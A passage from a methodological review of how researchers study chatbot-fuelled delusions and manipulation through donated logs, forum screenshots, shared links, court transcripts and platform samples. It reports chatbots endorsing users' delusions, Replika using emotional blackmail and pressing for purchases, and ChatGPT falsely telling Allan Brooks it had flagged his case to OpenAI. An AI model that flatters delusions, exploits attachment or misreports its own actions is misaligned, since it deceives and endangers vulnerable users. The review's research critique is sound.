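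The existing logs would allow a better comparison. Researchers could take all of one person's conversations that reached, say, message 100, and compare how many more messages the person sent that evening, in any thread, when the chatbot had just declared affection and when it hadn't. This would replace the fraction with something known at the time, hold the person constant, and keep the habit of staying in one thread from inflating the result. It still couldn't account for the person's mood, because someone may invite affection on the nights when they plan to stay up late.

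Only random assignment would deal with that. Researchers could randomly assign consenting adults to chat for a few weeks with one of two versions of a chatbot that are equally warm and capable, only one of which declares affection. If the people with the affectionate version sent more messages and came back on more days, the declarations would be the cause. Running this test on people during a delusional episode would be wrong, so the results would apply to ordinary users but perhaps not to people like these 19. A company could run the same test with far more people.

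### Who drives the false beliefs?

In these logs, the false beliefs began in different ways. One participant gave the chatbot a large amount of text about AI consciousness and superintelligence. Another asked it to disregard reality. A third came to believe they could see into the future, a belief that grew out of the chatbot's incorrect explanation of physics.

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to measure who influences whom once such a conversation is under way. They used 390,447 messages from 19 donors, and the judge labeled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. They asked whether a user's delusional messages are easier to predict when the chatbot's earlier messages are also known.

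In their model, every delusional message gives the conversation a push toward more delusion, and the push fades with each turn. Four kinds of push are possible: from the chatbot to the user, from the user to the chatbot, and from each of them to their own later messages. For the user's next message, the model is:

log-odds of a delusional message = the user's baseline + b₁ × (accumulated influence of the chatbot) + b₂ × (accumulated influence of the user's own messages)

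The accumulated influence shrinks by a fixed proportion after each turn, and each new delusional message adds to it. If the influence halves every turn, a delusional message on every turn never builds up to more than the influence of one new message. If it takes ten turns to halve, the same messages build up to about 14 times that. A weak influence can therefore add up to more than a strong one if it fades slowly enough.

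The team compared this model with one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. The full model fitted much better, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988, but with nearly 400,000 messages even a small improvement in prediction can produce a very large statistic. The estimates are therefore more informative. In the table, an odds multiplier of 3 would raise a 10% chance of a delusional message to 25%.

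| Direction of influence | Average odds multiplier | Messages with the odds raised at least 7.4 times | How many messages raised influence lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 3.0 | 25.8% | 17 |
| User to their own later messages | 1.5 | 2.8% | 10 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.5 | 0.8% | 9 |
| User to chatbot | 1.3 | 3.2% | 4 |

(The last column counts only the messages of the speaker being influenced, and stops where the pattern is no longer distinguishable from chance.)

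Mehta and colleagues conclude that users set off sharp, brief jumps in delusional content, while chatbots keep that content going. On average, the chatbot's earlier messages predicted a user's delusional messages about as strongly as the user's own earlier messages did. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages was by far the strongest effect. The researchers attribute this to the tendency of language models to stay consistent with what they have already written, and think this tendency matters more than sycophancy.

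If the researchers are right, a chatbot could sustain a delusion for hours without anyone having designed it to hold the user's attention. But the study defines influence as Granger causality, meaning that one series of events helps forecast another better than the second series' own past does alone. The researchers say this isn't proof of cause and effect.

Suppose a user is convinced all evening that he has invented faster-than-light travel. He says so in some messages and just writes "ok, next section" in others. The chatbot restates the theory in nearly every reply, so its last reply is a better sign of his belief than his own last message, and it helps predict when he will next state the belief openly. The model would count this as influence from the chatbot, even if nothing the chatbot wrote had affected him.

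Labeling errors make this more likely, and the model treats all the labels as correct. In the check against human readers, a third of the judge's flags for delusional user messages were wrong, and it missed a fifth of the delusional messages. The less accurately the labels record what the user expressed, the more a chatbot that keeps repeating the user's ideas will seem to add. The judge also saw the three preceding messages, so a delusional message may have made it more likely to flag the next one.

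The researchers' model also resets all influence to zero at the start of each conversation. This is reasonable for a chatbot without memory, but people keep their beliefs when they open a new chat. One participant pasted the same message into many conversations to bring back the chatbot's personality. The model can't connect those conversations, so it may well underestimate how persistent the users' own beliefs were.

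The study is some evidence that the chatbots' messages help predict what users say later. It doesn't rule out that both sides were following a shared topic. A model that included such a topic would be a stricter test, and other researchers could try it because Mehta and colleagues are releasing the labels, though not the text. Because the study covers only messages in which the chatbot endorsed a delusion, it doesn't show what would have happened if the chatbot had disagreed. Psychiatrists have long known that contradicting a patient's delusion is not an effective treatment.

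### Several studies of largely the same people

Interviews can cover what happened outside the chat. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Many had started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or grand theories, sometimes treating the chatbot as an intellectual authority. Some publicized their work, contacted outsiders or pursued patents. They also described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships, which may not appear in a log.

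These accounts are retrospective. According to the project's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, the team recruited the nine from an online community of people with such experiences and interviewed each for 60 to 90 minutes. One said the chatbot had been "planting seeds of grandiosity". That description may be accurate, but members of a support community also learn from one another how to explain what happened to them. One interviewee still planned to keep using chatbots because they were so good for productivity.

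The coded logs, the dynamics study, the interviews and the replay tests draw on largely the same people, so they are not four separate confirmations of the same story. The dynamics study has 19 donors from the same support group and media contacts as the original 19, and almost the same number of messages. *DelusionEval* takes its conversations from 18 participants in the original collection. Moore and colleagues say that the interviews also include many of their participants. The research teams overlap too, and Jared Moore is an author of all four studies.

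All four studies use logs from the same 19 people, so if these people are unusual, all four results will be affected. Three of the studies also use the same codes, so any errors in the codes will affect all three. For example, Moore and colleagues find that chatbots endorse delusions in 29.4% of their messages, and Mehta and colleagues find that those endorsements persist, but both results rely on the same labels.

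The studies still complement each other. An interview can confirm that a person contacted the authorities after the chatbot encouraged it, and a log can correct the person's memory of who suggested it. To find out whether the patterns hold for other people, a different team would have to recruit elsewhere (for instance, through psychiatric clinics), include users of other chatbots, and label the messages with its own codes.

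## Transcripts made public by users, journalists and courts

Researchers can also study conversations that are already public. Users post screenshots on forums, share links to whole chats and give their logs to reporters, and some people file transcripts in court. Someone chose each of these conversations for a reason, such as amusing other users or winning a lawsuit. Public transcripts are therefore a poor guide to how often a chatbot behaves in a certain way, but a reliable transcript can still show that the behavior occurred.

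### Screenshots from online forums

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, collected six years of images that users had posted on the largest Reddit forum about Replika, up to March 2023. They extracted the text with text-recognition software and dropped images with no usable text, which left 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users. To tell the speakers apart, the software assigned text on the left to Replika and text on the right to the user. The paper gives no error rate for this step.

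Two researchers read 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts and developed 13 codes for harmful behavior. GPT-4o then coded the rest. The paper reports harmful behavior in 29.3% of all excerpts, but the researchers found it in only 454 (22.7%) of the 2,000 they read. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in a random sample of that size, so GPT-4o probably flagged more than the researchers would have. At their rate, the collection would contain about 8,000 harmful excerpts instead of the published 10,371.

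The manipulation code covers 365 excerpts, about 1% of the total, and includes gaslighting, emotional blackmail, deception and persuading users to buy things in the app. In one example, a user says they couldn't afford a necklace for their Replika, Replika asks for one anyway, and the user promises to try. A separate code for control covers another 639 excerpts, including a reply that tells a user to leave work early "because you want to spend more time with me", which also plays on the user's attachment. Together the two codes cover 2.8% of the excerpts.

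Zhang and colleagues write that Replika "frequently leverages manipulative tactics to drive commercial benefits". Their count doesn't support "frequently", and a screenshot can't show whether the company designed the chatbot to ask for necklaces. But each screenshot comes with the user's post about it, which a donated log lacks. If the user writes that a reply hurt them, researchers have some evidence of its effect, although many posts didn't mention feelings.

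For *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) used 2022 and 2023 screenshots from several companion forums, including those for Character.AI and Replika. They used Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can read images, to find 39,554 screenshots of chatbot conversations and transcribe each message with its speaker and position. Three annotators checked 200 screenshots and found the transcription about 90% accurate. Half of the conversations had five messages or fewer. Both studies cover the Replika forum from January 2022 to March 2023, so they probably share some screenshots.

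The team scored every message for eight emotions and found that the emotions in the chatbots' replies tended to follow those in the users' messages, most strongly for joy. In one test, the average similarity between a user's message and the reply was 0.46, well above zero. This shows very little, because the emotion scores are never negative and so the similarity can't fall below zero. A better test found that the emotions of users and chatbots in the same conversation were more alike than those of randomly paired ones. Even this is weak evidence of manipulation, since a kind reply to someone who is grieving will often sound sad too.

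### Who starts the harmful exchanges?

Chu and colleagues also ran the messages through OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text for categories such as violence and harassment. About 27% of the conversations contained a message with a high score. Their counts by message position don't support their claim that users "overwhelmingly initiate" harmful dialogue. The table adds up the first high-scoring messages from each side at the first four positions in the screenshots.

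| Type of content | First high-scoring messages from users | First high-scoring messages from chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 164 | 70 |
| Sexual | 1,268 | 1,262 |
| Violence | 1,476 | 1,909 |
| Harassment | 1,947 | 2,339 |

Users exceed chatbots in every category only at the first position. By the fourth, chatbots exceed users in violence and harassment and match them in sexual content.

A screenshot is also most misleading at its first message, because that is rarely the first message of the chat. If a chatbot insults a user and the user crops the image just below the insult, the user's angry reply looks like the start of the quarrel. Zhang and colleagues face the same problem when they sort harmful exchanges by whether Replika or the user started them.

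When users wrote something sexual or violent, the chatbots "played along" in roughly 60% to 70% of cases. GPT-4.1 assigned that label, and its labels matched those of human annotators on only 61% of the 100 replies they checked. The 60% to 70% range probably includes a good deal of harmless role-play.

Some users set out to get shocking replies. In a popular challenge on the Replika forum, they gave the chatbot imaginary guns or knives to see what it would do. Humor was the most common theme in comments on posts with harmful chatbot messages, so users have a reason to provoke the chatbot and post the result. The chatbot still wrote the reply, but a reader who sees only the last few messages may not know that the user was trying to provoke it.

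### What a screenshot leaves out

Role-play is even harder to recognize in a screenshot than in a log, because the screenshot may leave out the request that started it. On Character.AI, the user or someone else may also have described the character as clingy and jealous, and the screenshot would not show that description.

Rejected replies are missing from posted transcripts too, so readers will assume that the posted reply was the first one the user got. Users can also alter the chatbot's words without leaving a visible trace. Some companion apps let them rewrite its messages, and anyone with a web browser can change the text on a page before taking a screenshot.

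Longer excerpts may include the request for role-play, but they don't show rejected replies or character settings. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their screenshots overrepresent extreme exchanges and recommend that future studies use full chat histories volunteered by users.

### Shared links

ChatGPT users can create a link that lets other people read a conversation. A shared link usually shows much more of the conversation than a screenshot does, and the page is on OpenAI's website, so the user can't simply retype a reply. But the page may not show the stored notes or personal instructions that influenced the answers.

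For *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here’s what people really use it for* (2025), *The Washington Post* downloaded 93,268 shared conversations from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of web pages. It analyzed the 47,000 that were mainly in English, all from June 2024 to August 2025. In more than one in ten, people discussed abstract subjects, such as the nature of reality or their ideas for medical breakthroughs. Many ordinary conversations start this way, as do some delusional ones.

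Reporters sorted a random sample of 500 conversations by topic and gave a margin of error of 4.36 percentage points. That margin accounts only for random error in sampling from the 47,000 conversations, not for differences between shared chats and the far larger number that people keep private.

Summaries of the analysis differ on what people want from ChatGPT. Slashdot's *Analyzing 47,000 ChatGPT Conversations Shows Echo Chambers, Sensitive Data* highlights that people overwhelmingly want advice and companionship, not help with productivity. Embry's *Washington Post Analysis Shows We Are Talking Too Much* reports that most people want specific information. Both findings could be true if "advice" includes looking things up, but neither describes ChatGPT's behavior.

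The *Post* found that ChatGPT began its replies with some form of "yes" almost ten times as often as with some form of "no". This suggests sycophancy, but many of the "yes" replies may have answered questions like "Can you shorten this?" To measure sycophancy, a reader would have to pick out the messages in which the user was wrong and count how often ChatGPT agreed.

### Is pressing "share" consent to research?

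Someone who sends a colleague a link to a chat has agreed to let the colleague read it, but she hasn't been asked about research and may not expect anyone else to find the page. In July 2025, after shared chats had turned up in Google results, OpenAI removed the option that made them searchable and said that people had made some chats public by accident. This did not remove copies saved elsewhere. The *Post* published its analysis four months later and acknowledged that many of the users might not have known that the archive had kept their chats.

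Researchers have more reason to treat a forum post as public, because the user posted it for strangers to read, but the user still expected those strangers to be other Replika fans. ShareGPT falls in between. Its users chose to publish their chats, but few people sharing a funny poem would have expected it to be used to train a chatbot. In 2023, the developers of the chatbot Vicuna trained it on about 70,000 ShareGPT chats.

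Pressing "share" makes a chat accessible, but it doesn't give the informed consent that donating a log does. Counting topics across thousands of shared chats exposes each user very little, but quoting a user's message about her divorce exposes her much more because anyone can search for the exact words. A researcher should get her permission to quote it if possible, and otherwise paraphrase.

Zhang and colleagues had approval from their university's ethics board and reworded their examples to protect users, so readers can't see exactly what Replika wrote. Small changes in wording can matter when judging whether a message is manipulative.

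### The Allan Brooks conversation

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, became convinced during a conversation with ChatGPT that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. ChatGPT also led him to believe that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger and that its fate depended on him. *The New York Times* analyzed the conversation in August 2025. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that it took 300 hours over about three weeks, about 14 hours a day. Brooks stopped believing ChatGPT's claims with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

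Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the *Times* story and asked Brooks for the full transcript. His copy was therefore close to a donated log, although the public knows the case mainly through excerpts. A million words take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute, which is why few people study a conversation like this from beginning to end.

Adler found false claims by ChatGPT that a reader of excerpts could easily have missed. After Brooks realized that ChatGPT had been feeding his delusions, it told him that it was reporting the conversation to OpenAI, that "multiple critical flags have been submitted from within this session", and that people at the company would review the case. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, and even he began to wonder whether ChatGPT had gained the ability to report conversations. When he asked OpenAI, the company confirmed that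 it hadn't.

These replies come close to manipulation. They led a frightened man to believe, falsely, that help was on its way, which could have kept him talking or discouraged him from looking for help elsewhere. The transcript doesn't show that they had either effect. Brooks contacted OpenAI's support staff himself, more than once, and according to Adler received mostly generic answers, including advice on how to personalize ChatGPT. The evidence for this is Brooks's correspondence with the company, not the chat.

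Adler also ran automated classifiers on the log. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's replies showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. Like the rates from the 19 logs of people who reported harm, these figures lack a comparison with ordinary conversations.

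Adler argues that OpenAI had tools that could detect this behavior but didn't connect them to its other safeguards. The classifier results support the claim that the tools could detect it, but the log can't show whether OpenAI had connected them internally. To explain ChatGPT's behavior, Adler points to a mix of product design, the model's tendencies, the way some people use it and the support around it.

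### What a complete log adds to excerpts

Accurate quotations from the same conversation can leave readers with opposite impressions of a chatbot. In April 2025, Alex Taylor, a man with schizoaffective disorder and bipolar disorder, told ChatGPT that he planned to "spill blood". According to Nolan, who cites reporting by *Rolling Stone*, ChatGPT's first replies seemed to encourage his anger, and its later ones urged him to get help. Police shot and killed him that day after he reportedly charged at them with a knife. An article could make ChatGPT look reckless or careful depending on which replies it quoted. The full exchange lets readers see both kinds of reply and how long the change took.

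A complete log also shows what the user contributed. Calling a user a genius after he has asked forty times for an honest opinion is different from doing so after he has asked the chatbot to stop criticizing him. Readers can also check whether a shocking line was typical of the conversation or appeared only once.

Journalists rarely publish a complete log. Readers who see only excerpts have to trust the journalist's choice, much as they trust a user's choice of screenshot. A good journalist will at least say how long the conversation was and how often the quoted behavior occurred.

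### Transcripts in lawsuits

Lawyers openly select passages that support their claim. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. The newsletter article *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* outlines the case. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* quotes some of ChatGPT's most disturbing replies and counts 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT. In its answer that November, OpenAI objected that the complaint quoted the chats selectively and said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help.

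Both counts could be correct. A reply that gives the number of a suicide hotline adds to both totals, so neither total shows how often ChatGPT made things worse. A chatbot can also recommend a hotline in one message and undermine that advice in the next. To judge this, a reader would need the replies in order, with the messages they answered. OpenAI submitted fuller transcripts to the court under seal, which protected the boy's privacy but left the public with only the passages each side selected. The parties offered those passages as evidence, and they are not court findings.

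Michigan Public (2026) reports that Brooks also sued OpenAI, in November 2025, as part of a group of lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had caused mental health crises and deaths. He now has a legal interest in how he describes the conversation. But the log predates the lawsuit by months, and nothing suggests that he was already planning to sue when he wrote his messages.

Companies also choose what to publish outside court. In a post quoted by Santa Clara University, Adler warns that AI companies tend to share information suggesting they are "on top of mental health impacts". As critics, he and Brooks also have reasons to pick the worst passages. A complete log that both sides accept is more useful than excerpts chosen by either side.

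Embry warns lawyers that chatbot conversations may be open to discovery, the process in which each side of a lawsuit can demand relevant records from the other. The user and the company can then compare their copies, and each has good reason to look for changes in the other's version. Researchers can rarely demand such a comparison, and they may not benefit from one made during a lawsuit if the records stay sealed after the case ends.

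### How to check that a transcript is authentic

A researcher who receives a transcript should ask for the export file instead of screenshots or pasted text, because someone faking the file would have to make all its times, model names and message IDs consistent. Users can still edit the file, so it is safer for the researcher to watch the user request it and download it with them. For a single chat, the researcher can ask the user to log in and open the conversation on the company's website, which takes a few minutes and leaves much less room for tampering.

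Another way to check a log is to compare it with messages the user sent others at the time. Excerpts sent to a friend or a complaint to the company should match the log's dates and wording. Brooks had sent parts of his conversation to OpenAI's support staff, so the company could compare them with the log.

A company's response can also help authenticate a transcript. When *Fortune* asked OpenAI about Adler's findings, a spokesperson replied that "these interactions were with an earlier version of ChatGPT". OpenAI would have had good reason to say so if it doubted the transcript, though its reply doesn't confirm every line.

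Typing the user's messages into the chatbot again is a weak test of whether a transcript is real, because the model may have changed and even the same model can answer the same message differently. A similar reply makes the transcript more plausible, but a different reply doesn't show that it is fake.

### What a single transcript can prove

A verified transcript proves that a chatbot gave a particular reply. The Brooks log, for example, shows that ChatGPT repeatedly and falsely told a distressed user that it had alerted OpenAI.

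The same log can't show how common chatbot-related delusions are. Adler calls them "common enough" that he doesn't consider them a glitch, while *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* states that they have affected very few people "as far as anyone knows". Nolan cites an estimate of at least 17 reported cases of people falling into delusional spirals after long chatbot conversations. This count leaves out people who never told a journalist or a doctor, and it comes without the total number of users needed to calculate a rate.

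OpenAI, which knows how many people use ChatGPT, estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis. That would be about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users at the time. NPR, whose report Michigan Public carried, could not verify the figure. The estimate describes users' condition rather than ChatGPT's replies, so it includes people whom ChatGPT sensibly urged to see a doctor and leaves out people it manipulated who showed no such signs.

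## Who donates, what gets shared, and how far that skews the picture

Outside researchers can study a conversation only if the user uses the chatbot enough to qualify, agrees to donate, and hands over that particular conversation, and the researchers then keep it. The study will overstate how common manipulative conversations are if they are more likely than ordinary ones to meet these conditions, and understate it if they are less likely to. An estimate of how often a chatbot behaves in a certain way can be off by a factor of 50 because of this selection bias.

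### The four filters

Most donation studies admit only regular users. Karnam and colleagues required at least 100 conversations, and Sehgal and colleagues drew on people who used ChatGPT at least once a week. Heavy users give researchers more to read, but their chats differ from other people's. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) compared heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken conversation feature, with randomly chosen users of it. The study looked for affective cues, which are signs of emotional involvement such as a user expressing affection. Heavy users' conversations contained more cues of every kind, and ChatGPT used pet names in them more than twice as often.

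People also choose which version of a product to use. In everyday use, most affective cues were 3 to 10 times as common in spoken conversations as in typed ones. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab then randomly assigned 981 people to versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice led to more affective cues, though the experiment gave many participants set topics, which may have hidden a real difference. They suggest that people who want emotional conversation tend to choose voice. If so, a study that recruited voice users could find a lot of emotional talk even if voice did not cause it.

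Most people who could donate their chat histories choose not to. About 27% of eligible people donated in the study that supplied Sehgal and colleagues with logs, as did 21% of those surveyed in the study of Character.AI users.

The donation method determines how much choice donors have over individual conversations. Someone who uploads a full export can leave out only what they deleted beforehand. The Character.AI donors could also cut passages before uploading. Someone who posts a link or a screenshot picks one conversation out of hundreds.

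Researchers then select from these logs. Moore and colleagues kept only logs with signs of delusional thinking, and Chu and colleagues kept about a quarter of their companion transcripts. Both choices suited the research question, but rates calculated from the remaining logs apply only to those logs.

### How sharing can turn 0.1% into 4.8%

Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations with a chatbot is manipulative. Users share 5% of the manipulative ones, because they are shocking or upsetting, and 0.1% of the ordinary ones. For a million conversations, this gives:

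| | All conversations | Shared conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 1,000 | 50 |
| Ordinary | 999,000 | 999 |
| Manipulative share | 0.1% | 4.8% |

Even a researcher who collected all 1,049 shared chats and coded every one correctly would find manipulation in 50 of them (4.8%), about 48 times the true rate.

The general rule is easiest to write in odds, here the number of manipulative conversations divided by the number of ordinary ones:

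odds among shared chats = odds among all chats × (sharing rate for manipulative chats / sharing rate for ordinary chats)

In the example, the odds rise from 1/999 to 50/999. Only the ratio of the two sharing rates matters. If users shared a tenth as many chats of both kinds, the researcher would have far less material but would still get 4.8%. Collecting more shared chats makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

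To work back from 4.8% to the true rate, the researcher has to know how many times as likely users are to share a manipulative chat as an ordinary one. If they are 50 times as likely, the true rate is 0.1%. If they are 5 times as likely, it is about 1%. If embarrassment makes them half as likely, it is about 9%. None of the donation studies discussed so far measured this ratio.

The other filters multiply the odds in the same way. If the researcher took shared chats only from heavy users, and their chats had three times the odds of being manipulative, about 13% of the collection would be manipulative. Filters can also offset each other. A study might get roughly the right rate by luck if it recruited people with unusually troubling chats and they deleted the worst ones before sharing.

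Selection can also create false correlations. Suppose some people donate because they are unhappy and others because they love their chatbot. Happy donors will then mostly be people who love their chatbot, since unhappiness gave them no reason to donate. Among donors, loving the chatbot would be correlated with happiness, even if the two were unrelated among all users.

### Who donated on Character.AI

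*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* gives an unusually good view of who donates, because all 1,131 participants filled in the survey, including the 894 who didn't share their chats. A regression in the supplement estimates how each characteristic was related to the odds of donating, with the others held constant. The table converts some of these estimates into multipliers.

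| Characteristic | Odds of donating multiplied by | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Being single | 1.49 | 1.09 to 2.05 |
| Disclosing more to chatbots | 1.46 | 1.22 to 1.77 |
| Having used chatbots longer | 1.28 | 1.09 to 1.52 |
| Using chatbots mainly for companionship | 0.98 | 0.60 to 1.55 |
| Higher well-being | 0.83 | 0.73 to 0.93 |
| Using chatbots more intensively | 0.57 | 0.47 to 0.68 |

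Multiplying the odds by 1.49 would raise a 20% chance of donating to 27%. The figures for being single and for companionship compare yes with no, while the others are for one step on a scale, so the sizes of the two kinds of figure aren't directly comparable.

Donors disclosed more to chatbots, had used them longer, were more often single and reported lower well-being. Their chats probably contain more personal talk and distress than the average participant's. Emotional or social support came up in 80.3% of donated sessions, a share that may therefore be too high for Character.AI users in general.

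People who used chatbots mainly for companionship were about as likely to donate as other users, but the estimate is imprecise. Their odds of donating could have been anywhere from 40% lower to 55% higher. A more precise estimate would have been useful because the study is about these users.

The supplement contradicts itself on how intensively donors used chatbots. The regression gives a clearly negative coefficient (−0.57), and its caption says that people who used chatbots more intensively were less likely to donate, but the running text says that donors had "higher interaction intensity". Both could be true if the text meant a simple average, because people who have used chatbots longer also tend to use them more intensively. But the text cites the regression for its claim, so a wording error is more likely.

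If the table is right, some of the most attached users are missing from the donated logs. The intensity scale measures time spent as well as how many chatbots people feel they can talk to about private matters and whether they would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared. People who score high on such questions are presumably the most easily influenced by a chatbot that exploits attachment, and they seem to have been the least willing to show researchers their chats.

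### The Heckman correction and what it assumes

The researchers tried to adjust for these differences with a Heckman correction. This method uses facts known about everyone in the survey to estimate each person's chance of donating. The analysis of the donated chats then includes a term that reflects how unlikely each donor was to donate.

Suppose the model gives a man a 5% chance of donating and he donates anyway. He probably had a reason that the survey didn't record, such as unusually strong feelings about his chatbot. If unlikely donors like him also have more companionship chats than their other characteristics would predict, the extra term captures that pattern and the model adjusts its estimates.

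In symbols, there are two equations:

a person donates if a × (known characteristics) + u is greater than 0

outcome = b × (known characteristics) + e

Here u stands for unrecorded reasons for donating, and e for unrecorded influences on the outcome, which might be the share of a person's chats that are about companionship. If u and e are related, a regression on donors alone can give the wrong value for b. To estimate how closely they are related, the correction assumes that u and e together follow a normal distribution, a bell curve in two dimensions. Researchers can't fully check this assumption because it also covers people who didn't donate, whose chats they never see.

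The method is much more reliable if the researchers know something that affects whether people donate but has no effect on the outcome. For example, they could randomly offer half of the participants $5 and the other half $15. The payment would affect who donates but not what anyone had typed months earlier. Any difference between the two groups' donated chats would show how reluctant donors differ from willing ones.

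The Character.AI study predicts who donated from length of use, gender, age and relationship status, and its analysis of well-being adjusts for the same characteristics. Its correction for who donated therefore seems to rest almost entirely on the bell-curve assumption. The prediction also leaves out disclosure and intensity, although both were clearly linked to donating.

One result in the study's main text suggests that the correction was based on little information. In the equation for the share of a person's sessions that are about companionship, the starting value is 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.86 to 3.22. That interval extends far beyond the possible range of a share, which is 0 to 1. Even a perfect correction would adjust only for who donated and couldn't restore the passages that donors had cut.

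### The Pennsylvania funnel

Sehgal and colleagues, most of them at the University of Pennsylvania, report how many people remained at each stage. In the study that first collected the ChatGPT histories, 4,600 people answered the eligibility questions, 2,884 qualified, and 767 finished the study and donated. In July and August 2026, the team invited these 767 people to upload their records of paid online studies as well. Of those invited, 425 did, and 408 of them had usable records. The final sample is 14% of those who originally qualified, and Sehgal and colleagues call it "a multiply selected cohort".

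There was almost no difference between the 425 donors who gave something further and the 342 who did not. The typical person in both groups had about one ChatGPT conversation every four days and sent 1.18 messages a day. The groups were also similar in age, gender, ethnicity and country.

This is somewhat reassuring about the second request, but everyone in the comparison had already donated a ChatGPT history. The comparison leaves out the 2,117 eligible people who didn't donate at the earlier stage, where the loss was much larger. A list of completed studies is also far less intimate than a chat history, so people's willingness to share one doesn't reliably predict their willingness to share the other.

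Not all of the 2,117 refused, since some may have run out of time or failed to get the export to work. These people probably differ less from donors than do those who looked through their chats and decided against donating. A research team could separate the two groups by asking everyone a few questions about their chatbot use before mentioning donation, then asking those who drop out why they did.

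### When the worst cases go missing

Donors who remove conversations out of embarrassment lower the measured rate of manipulation. Suppose again that 1 in 1,000 conversations is manipulative, and that donors remove 30% of these and 2% of the rest. The measured rate falls from 0.1% to about 0.07%. This error is small compared with the one from selective sharing, but the error can be far larger when some people donate no logs at all.

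The people a chatbot has affected most may be unable to donate their logs because they are in hospital or have deleted their account to break the habit. Others may not want to, because they still trust the chatbot and see nothing to report. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found signs of this in conversations with Claude. Most users who appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it kept expressing the belief and showed no regret. A call for donations from people who feel that a chatbot has harmed them wouldn't reach these users.

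Users can rate a Claude conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. If people enjoy being flattered into a false belief, they won't complain about it, so a collection of complaints will mostly contain cases in which the user has already seen through the flattery.

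People who don't donate matter most when a few users account for most of the manipulative conversations. Suppose 1% of users account for half of these conversations and are half as likely as others to donate. A study with 300 donors would then include one or two of these users on average, and would have a 22% chance of including none. A study that included none would miss half of the manipulative conversations, while one that happened to include five would overestimate how common manipulation is.

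### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, could use logs held by the platform, so they didn't need donors. They took a random sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 and looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation might lead the user to form false beliefs about reality, leave moral judgments to Claude, or hand over personal decisions and actions.

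A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations in which none of this was likely to matter, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each form in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four circumstances that might make users easier to influence, such as emotional attachment to Claude or a personal crisis. The team used Clio, the privacy tool that Tamkin and colleagues described.

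Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three severe forms, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two forms were rarer, but each still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 1 conversation in 300 showed a user in severe distress or crisis.

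These rates depend heavily on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development, which made up about 40% of the total. A chatbot used mostly to talk about relationships could have a much higher overall rate than Claude, even if it answered every question the same way.

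### What the 0.076% leaves out

The study doesn't measure manipulation directly. It counts a conversation as severe for false beliefs if Claude confirms a delusion or provides fabricated information. Excessive agreement was the most common cause, and outright fabrication was rare. The ratings for moral judgments and actions mostly describe what the user does. If a woman asks Claude to write every message to her boyfriend and sends them unchanged, the conversation may count even if Claude never pushed her toward anything.

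The severe rates are also less certain than their narrow margins of error suggest. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but that includes any conversation the model rated "severe" and the human rated "moderate". For false beliefs, the severe rate of 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations, and at least 6,000 others were moderate. If the model had wrongly rated a tenth of 6,000 moderate conversations as severe, those 600 would make up about half of the severe group.

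The figures could also be too low. The screening model dropped just over 10% of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating before the main analysis. The researchers also rated each conversation by itself, so they couldn't see influence that builds up over weeks of separate chats.

They did find signs that some users had actually adopted false beliefs (0.048% of conversations) or taken actions that didn't fit their own values (0.018%). They think these figures are probably minimums, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. But false alarms could inflate the figures, as with any rare behavior.

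Even Anthropic had to use a selected sample to study change over time, because it keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited period. Its team used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, from late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common in these, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues warn that such data may overrepresent problematic conversations. They also point out that as Claude got better at ordinary tasks, users may have submitted fewer ratings about simple failures. Troubling conversations would then make up a larger share of the rated sample, even if they had not become more common overall.

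### How OpenAI looked for emotional use

Phang and colleagues studied more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, but these were not a random sample of ChatGPT use. The main analysis used only English conversations in Advanced Voice Mode. Its heavy users had each been among the 1,000 most active voice users on at least one day. The researchers chose this group because they expected emotional use to be concentrated there.

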